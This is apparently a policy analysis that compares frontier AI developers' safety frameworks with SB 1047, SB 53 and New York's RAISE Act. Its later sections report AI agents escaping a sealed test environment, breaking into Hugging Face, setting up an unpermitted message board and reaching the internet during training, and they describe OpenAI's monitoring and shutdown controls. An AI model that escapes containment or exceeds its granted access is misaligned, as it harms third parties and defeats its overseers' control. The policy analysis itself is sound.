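| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes | The board, after consulting the Trust | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | The company, under a less detailed procedure | The developer, under the procedure in its protocol |
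| Who oversees compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer, with reports to the board | The advisory group and the Safety and Security Committee | Internal councils | Senior personnel, a yearly auditor and the Attorney General |
| What the public sees | The policy, a change log and Risk Reports | The framework and reports on new models | The framework and reports on models | Redacted protocol and redacted audit report |
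| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedures; some reviews of Risk Reports | Outside testing of some safeguards | Little outside accountability | Yearly audit of procedures and of reasonable care |
| After a breach | Internal investigation | Internal review | Internal review | Court orders, and penalties for harm or an imminent threat |

The companies' policies differ most from the bill in what happens after a breach. If an Anthropic employee reports a breach and the company finds the report justified, it takes whatever corrective action it considers proportionate. It must tell the board promptly if the breach involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. Under SB 1047, the employee could have gone to the Attorney General, who could have sued. Except where later laws such as SB 53 apply, a company that breaks its own policy decides what to do about it.

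### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026). The October 2024 version still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks at an acceptable level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

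Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that an executive told Time it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

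In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Many of these outsiders expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic's argument is a good reason to abandon a pause that has become futile, but a weaker reason to give up the pledge before then. The company could have kept the pledge and added an exception for when a less careful competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic instead continues by default. It commits to a delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one can make a strong case for its safety. Competitors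 keep their plans secret, so Anthropic will often lack this evidence, and the commitment won't apply. One useful check is that the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the company goes ahead largely because others would create the same danger anyway.

SB 1047 would have allowed Anthropic to make this amendment, and Anthropic published it faster than the bill required. The new text would still have had to specify protections that amounted to reasonable care. A protocol that let Anthropic train a model without adequate safeguards would have been hard to defend. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would also still have applied.

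The bill would also have reduced the problem that Anthropic gave as its reason, which was that a company that pauses voluntarily can be overtaken by competitors that don't. The bill would have bound every competitor that trained a covered model and did business in California, so Anthropic would have had less reason to worry about OpenAI or Google. It could still have worried about being overtaken from abroad, because the bill would not have reached developers with no presence in California.

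### Rules that depend on a rival's behaviour

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

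The conditions would stop OpenAI from quietly matching a careless competitor, but they may not stop a gradual decline. Suppose three companies each release a model only after skilled testers have tried for a week to get past its filter and failed. The first company cuts the week to two days and releases a dangerous model. The second can then cut its own test to three days and still be more protective than the first. It can also argue that it adds little to the overall risk, because anyone who wants dangerous help can already get it from the first company. The third company can reason the same way. If it does, no company runs the week-long test any more, even though the second and third have kept all their promises.

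SB 1047's exclusion for publicly accessible information counted only sources "other than a covered model" or a derivative. A developer therefore could not have treated instructions for a weapon as public knowledge just because a rival's covered model was already giving them out. The developer could still have pointed to the rival when a court compared their protocols, but it would have been comparing itself with the worst example in the industry.

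Google DeepMind also warned, in the February 2025 version of its safety framework, that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers did something similar. It described the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Its reason, similar to Anthropic's, was that one company's protections do little for society if the others have none. Semafor reports that the chief executives of both companies suggested in early 2026 that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

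Google DeepMind's later revisions to its framework mostly covered more dangers and tightened standards, and they would have counted as ordinary amendments under SB 1047. Critics object less to the framework's content than to who applies it. The company decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its own response is good enough, and it can judge either question more leniently without changing the framework. A yearly audit would have made more difference here than a rule about publishing amendments.

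### Missed deadlines and disputed duties

Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late and responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed work, and wrote in its change log that teams had put frequent testing ahead of better methods. That is plausible, but any company that misses a deadline will be tempted to set a longer one. Under SB 1047, the delay would have been a breach, but it would have carried no penalty because nobody was hurt. The longer interval would have been lawful if a careful developer could have chosen it. An auditor would still have recorded the breach of the three-month rule, and Anthropic would have had to publish the finding.

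Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that staff had replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without amending the policy. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better and the old wording was ambiguous. Under the bill, even this improvement would have been a breach unless the protocol allowed substitutions.

A more substantial change came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. It excluded sophisticated insiders and any insiders working for a foreign state, whereas previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat in question required many people to have access to a model without safeguards, and that a widely shared method of bypassing the safeguards was more likely to provide this than a theft. SB 1047 would have made the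 change harder to justify, because its cybersecurity duty covered "advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors", which clearly include an employee spying for a foreign state. Anthropic could have replied that the bill required only protections appropriate to the model's risks.

OpenAI's best-documented dispute is over whether its framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that the company had released the model without these required safeguards. OpenAI answered that they were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*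 (2026) describes the exchange.

An outsider could not tell how long a model had to work alone, or on what tasks, before the duty applied, though OpenAI may have been right about the wording. Item (B) of the bill called for rules that a third party could check. A clause that met this standard might have required the safeguards for any high-risk model that completed at least half of a named set of eight-hour programming tasks without help. The experts and the company could then have looked up the model's score.

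### What an independent grading found

The most detailed comparison of these documents comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, giving quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, and are adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

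Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%. This suggests that companies could meet some of the criteria on which they scored poorly, since at least one competitor had already written down much of what the others lacked.

The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best combined score was 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still new. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Three other companies scored 25%, and the rest, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

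These figures measure what companies promise in writing, so a company that tests carefully but commits to little would score lower than one that makes excellent promises and breaks them. Scoring also takes judgement, and the graders based their criteria on a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, was one of them. The grades predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so the company earned first place with an earlier text that still contained the pledge to pause.

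SB 1047 would probably have raised the governance scores most, because it required named senior personnel, yearly audits and a procedure for changes. It would have done much less to improve how companies define the amount of risk they would tolerate, on which every company scored below 25%. Stelling and colleagues criticise terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" when they are used without measurable conditions, and the bill did not define its own standard of "unreasonable" risk either.

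They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment unless the company published a log of its changes with reasons. The bill would not have required companies to explain their revisions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The case is useful for judging duties that apply before release, because the main model involved was never meant for the public.

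During May and June, OpenAI trained several research models for internal use. In many of the training environments, the agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another, but a message board for agents emerged anyway. One of these models, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 in its report on the incident, eventually drove the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's first account, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026), described a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, which the company was running with weakened refusals of hacking requests. The agents escaped their sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and then used several more to get into Hugging Face's systems.

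OpenAI's framework was not well suited to this situation. Below the critical level, it required the main safeguards only before deployment, so it might never require them for a research model that the company didn't intend to release. The framework's duty to guard against misaligned models inside the company could have applied, but OpenAI had disputed its scope in February. Fortune notes that the agents reportedly worked independently for days, which seems to settle whether these models were capable of long-range autonomy.

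If the models were expensive enough to be covered, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to have a protocol before training any of them, whether or not it planned to release them. The protocol would have had to protect against harm from a model acting with little human oversight. The break-in itself was almost certainly not a critical harm, as nothing suggests it caused mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But the agents' escape from a sealed environment is evidence that the precautions would not have stopped something worse.

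The bill's general rules fit the case better than its specific ones. Its cybersecurity duty required developers to stop people from gaining access to a model, but in this case the model got out of its test environment. Its strict ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI had a good reason to test the model without its usual refusals. The Attorney General could have argued that such a test was not reasonable unless the environment could contain the model, but a court would have had to decide this without precedent. The duties to contain the model would have come mainly from item (A) and the general duty to take other appropriate measures.

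The reporting rule was weak in a different way, because its 72-hour deadline ran from when the developer learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred. A company that doesn't look for incidents learns of them late, and would therefore report them late. The rule covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example through a serious failure of the developer's controls, and the break-in would probably have qualified. Hugging Face detected the intruder, contained it and announced the attack before OpenAI publicly identified its own models as the source. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The bill contained no explicit duty to monitor a training run, so a good protocol would have had to include one.

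### OpenAI's rewrite and its call for safety cases

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the revision to the break-in and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Astra was not involved in the attack.

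For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning training on models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many projects involving Astra also remained paused until they met a stricter security standard. According to Fortune, the existing framework committed the company to pausing development at the critical level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI therefore honoured at least part of a demanding commitment, although some Astra training continued under the stricter controls. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide whether that was enough.

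The new monitoring rules are more precise than most of the framework. Software inspects a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the staff on call cannot rule out a likely breach of a critical security boundary within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the alert deadline and the pause were firm duties, these rules could have gone into an SB 1047 protocol with almost no other changes, and an auditor could have checked whether alerts were issued on time.

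It is less clear who was in charge of such work at the time. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The bill's yearly audit would have covered this question, giving the public more evidence than the newspaper's sources and OpenAI's denial.

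On 20 September, despite the new controls, a research model in training used a flaw in the network's configuration to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for up to 11 days, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). The company has since described a "control room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the shared computing infrastructure, so each research team doesn't have to build its own. A full shutdown under SB 1047 would also have had to stop the models that customers used.

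Also in September, OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before a frontier training run continues. In November, it described safety cases as part of its own process, which requires stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI accepted this would slow its releases.

This proposal goes further than the bill by requiring the developer to show that it is safe to continue a training run. Under SB 1047, once its protocol was in place, the example developer could have trained until October without stopping, unless a test result reached a trigger the developer had written itself or the Attorney General persuaded a court that it was being careless. With a safety case due at, say, 40% of the run, the developer would have had to stop in June and could have resumed only after showing from its results why the next stage was safe.

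How strict a safety case is depends on who judges it. If OpenAI's advisory group reviews the case and its leadership makes the decision, the company that wants to continue training also decides whether it can. Anthropic, whose current policy relies on similar arguments, wrote in version 3.0 that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.

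OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in favour of federal regulation, has also since moved towards outside rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, still asks for national regulation, now mandatory and based on models' capabilities, but promises that OpenAI will support state safety laws until Congress acts.

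## What later laws kept of the protocol duty

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act drew heavily on SB 1047. Drafts of both required a "safety and security protocol", which legislators later replaced with a looser document, the frontier AI framework.

### The working group's report

In September 2024, Newsom asked three experts to advise him on AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures.

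The case for disclosure rested partly on how little companies had published. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks, 31% for openness about measures to reduce them, and 15% for openness about a model's effects after release. Bommasani and colleagues argued that disclosures should often be public because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. They also pointed to tobacco and oil companies, which knew more about their products' dangers than they told the public.

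The report gave the state good reasons to keep SB 1047's requirement that companies publish their safety plans, but much less reason to drop the rest of the bill. It warned that transparency is often not enough without some means of verification, and developers can disclose only what they know. It also didn't object to prescriptive rules in principle. An industry can keep operating under such rules, as home builders do under California's building code, which limits the height of a household stair to 7.5 inches.

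### From protocol to framework

In July 2025, Wiener's new bill still used SB 1047's name for the document but had already dropped the standard of reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis that month, *SB 53* (2025), explained that the bill prescribed no particular standards. Developers only had to explain "whether and how" they assessed and managed catastrophic risks.

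The committee then strengthened the draft with amendments that required a protocol to state the developer's capability thresholds and what the developer would do when a model reached each one. The developer also had to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached a threshold.

Another amendment required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they controlled, but did not require them to have that ability. Yearly outside audits would have begun in 2030. The committee defended the audits by comparing developers to students, whom no teacher would trust to grade their own exams.

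Most of this was gone two months later. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, the changes answered opponents' concerns. The author dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and turned the protocol into a frontier AI framework. The wording also became weaker in ways the analysis does not detail. The July version required a protocol to describe its subjects "in specific detail", while the final law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. The final law keeps the thresholds, but it replaces the list of actions for each one with a general description of "applying mitigations" and omits the sentence about shutting down models.

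SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, under the ordinary rule for California statutes.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

The table compares SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it with the final text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the document | The developer of a model that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute, or of an expensive fine-tuned version | The developer of a model that took more than 10^26 operations, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
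| When the duty begins | Before training each covered model | When the company meets both tests, with no new deadline for each model |
| Required contents | Nine items, including protections that amount to reasonable care | A description of the developer's approach to ten subjects |
| Publication | Redacted copy, also sent to the Attorney General | Redacted copy on the company's website |
| Grounds for redaction | Public safety, trade secrets, legally confidential information | Much the same, plus cybersecurity and national security |
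| Reasons for redaction | Not required | Required, as far as it is safe to give them |
| Retention | The full text, while the model is available and for five more years | The redacted information, for five years |
| Review | Yearly | Yearly |
| Material changes | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days, with a justification |
| State access to the full text | The Attorney General, on request | No specific right |
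| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Full shutdown | The capability, and conditions for using it | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30%, if there is harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with or without harm |

SB 53's revenue test leaves a large gap. A laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, sell nothing, and train a model above the computing threshold. SB 1047 would have required a protocol before training. SB 53 requires no framework, however dangerous the model is, unless a company with enough revenue controls the laboratory. On release, the laboratory would have to publish only a short report on matters such as the model's languages and intended uses. SB 53 also covers some companies that SB 1047 would have missed, because it has no minimum training cost. If computing becomes cheaper and a company with enough revenue trains a model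 above the threshold for $60 million, it needs a framework.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. If its revenue is high enough, it therefore needs a framework from about the start of its first such training run. The same framework covers later models, and the company doesn't have to check before each new run that its protections are still good enough. It must publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, by the time it releases a model.

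Some of the ten subjects improve on SB 1047, including the company's capability thresholds, its use of outside evaluators, its response to incidents, and the risks from models it uses internally, such as a model evading the company's oversight. SB 1047 required no thresholds; California took that idea from the companies' voluntary policies and made it part of the law. But a company can satisfy the law by describing its approach, and if the requirement is to describe "whether and how" it uses outside evaluators, it could comply by saying that it uses none.

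SB 53 mentions care only in an opening finding that collective safety will depend partly on "frontier developers taking due care", and that finding creates no duty. The law also has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Negligence law still applies because SB 53 leaves developers' other legal duties in place, but developers don't have to write down in advance what reasonable care would involve.

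The dangers that a framework has to cover are also narrower. SB 1047 counted a cyberattack on critical infrastructure if a model gave precise instructions for it, while SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. The definition appears to exclude, for example, the risk that a gang uses a model as an expert adviser to black out a city, causing $2 billion of damage. The July draft would have included this risk because it covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

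SB 53 fixes one of SB 1047's omissions by requiring companies to give reasons for redactions, but its retention rule is weaker. A company that redacts must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law doesn't specify when that period begins. A company that redacts nothing has no duty under SB 53 to keep old versions. SB 53 also gives the Attorney General no right to see the full text on request. The office could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, but would need a reason to start one.

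### Small penalties and vague promises

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 about breaches that hurt nobody. Suppose the example developer had revenue of $600 million in 2025, so it needs a framework in 2026. The framework calls for monthly tests, and the company misses one. The missed test would not have led to a penalty under SB 1047 unless it caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the failure to comply with the framework alone, depending on how serious it was.

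That is 0.2% of the revenue at which the duty begins, and SB 1047 would have allowed a $15 million penalty for a first harmful violation by the same company. SB 53 itself also provides only for penalties, so to get a court order the Attorney General would probably have to rely on another statute, such as the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. This is stronger than the similar rule in SB 1047, which covered only statements that already violated other state law. However, SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

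Together, these rules give a cautious company a reason to be vague. If its framework lets only 25 named employees copy the model's weights, the company violates it by letting a 26th do so. If the company promises only to restrict access to staff with an appropriate need, the Attorney General would probably find it very hard to prove a breach. SB 1047's item (B) would have ruled out the vaguer promise, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

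A company might still write a precise framework to reassure its customers, or because its engineers need exact instructions. But it could instead put those instructions in an internal manual and publish a vague framework. Its duty to comply would then cover only what it had published.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, was much closer to SB 1047. It required large developers to put a written safety and security protocol in place before deploying a frontier model. Training alone did not trigger the duty, but deployment included the company's own use of the model for anything other than development, evaluation and legal compliance.

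New York took much of its wording from California with few changes. Its protocol had to describe protections that, "if successfully implemented", would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. SB 1047 used the same phrase but required protections that amounted to reasonable care. New York also kept the requirements for a testing procedure that covered modified models and models used to create others, a yearly review, publication with redactions, and retention of the full text for five years after deployment ended. The Attorney General and the state's homeland security division could ask to see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

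The bill had lost other parts before it passed. An earlier draft from the New York State Senate closely copied item (B), on checkable rules, and item (F), on how the developer would fulfil its duties. The text that passed kept only a requirement that the protocol "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act. A protocol can meet that requirement without containing any checkable rules. The bill had no provisions on shutting a model down or on audits, although the California committee's July analysis describes audits as the most significant difference between RAISE and SB 53.

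The bill went further than SB 1047 on small models. It covered models trained on the outputs of a larger frontier model to have similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This would have addressed part of Newsom's complaint that a law about the most expensive models would miss dangerous small ones. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and did not require proof of harm.

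SB 1047 was narrower than SB 53 about responsibility for what other people did with a model, because it set two conditions that SB 53 lacks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that under SB 1047 the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of those activities.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's amended text opens the main duty in the same words as SB 53, requiring developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. That duty is less specific than the protocol duty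 it replaced, so her complaint is an odd reason for the change. Matching California does let a company prepare one document for both states.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* reports that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

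Unlike California, New York will have an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that evaluates large developers, and the department has broad power to make rules. Developers will have to file disclosure statements every two years and pay fees that fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 1047 lost its specialist regulator when Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division. New York's office could do some of that division's work, and the department's rules might supply the detail that the statute leaves out.

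A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would require that detail by making the office adopt minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). Another Senate proposal would add reports by third-party verifiers. If both passed, New York would restore a standard for the document's contents, which it gave up when it copied California. It would also gain an outside check like the audits in SB 1047. The RAISE Act of June 2025 did not require such a check.

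### Written plans and audits elsewhere

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues listed Illinois among a few states considering similar bills, which would require frontier companies to publish safety and security protocols and undergo yearly third-party audits.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety and security framework, give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy without waiting for a request, and reassess the framework at least once a year. This disclosure rule is stricter than the one in SB 1047, which required companies to give a regulator the full text only on request, and is close to the bill's June 2024 draft. Signatories also agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with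 some exceptions, whereas SB 1047 required an audit of whether the company followed its own rules.

### The first year under SB 53

The Legislature found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Stelling and colleagues gave companies' frameworks low grades in December 2025, weeks before SB 53 took effect, which supports that criticism. SB 53 required companies to have a framework, but a company could comply with one that would have scored badly in that assessment.

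Anthropic and OpenAI now put their legal commitments in documents separate from their main safety policies. This is a sensible way to organise compliance, but makes it harder to tell which promises the state can enforce. If a company treats only the separate document as its framework under SB 53, breaking a stricter rule in its voluntary policy might not violate the law.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows why the wording matters. If the safety experts were right that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required more safeguards before release, and if that document was OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the release also violated state law. A court would have had to interpret an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI wrote, and the penalty would have been at most $1 million per violation. Outsiders can do little more than complain, because only the Attorney General can bring such a case.

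The Hugging Face break-in in July raised a different problem, because it may not have counted as a reportable incident. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has already suffered serious harm. The exception is when a model uses "deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, but it is less clear that they deceived anyone at OpenAI. SB 1047's reporting rule would have fitted the case better, because it did not depend on deception.

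The public may learn little about an incident even if a company reports it. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office must publish yearly summaries from 1 January 2027, but these will be anonymous and combine information from several incidents. Readers will therefore struggle to connect an incident with a rule in a particular company's framework.

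### Federal attempts to override state law

IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reported that Congress was considering a block on state AI laws when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The US Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 a few weeks later. On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome, according to Alston & Bird. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act eight days later. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid or Congress to replace it.

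*The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, borrows many of SB 53's definitions but defines incidents more broadly. It counts any loss of control of a frontier model, while SB 53 counts only a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified under the federal bill without any argument about deception.

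SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal standard, but this option does not cover the framework. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. If Congress set only a minimum standard, California could keep its framework duty and make it stricter. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers' safety plans, the duty would end, even if the federal law required no plan in its place.
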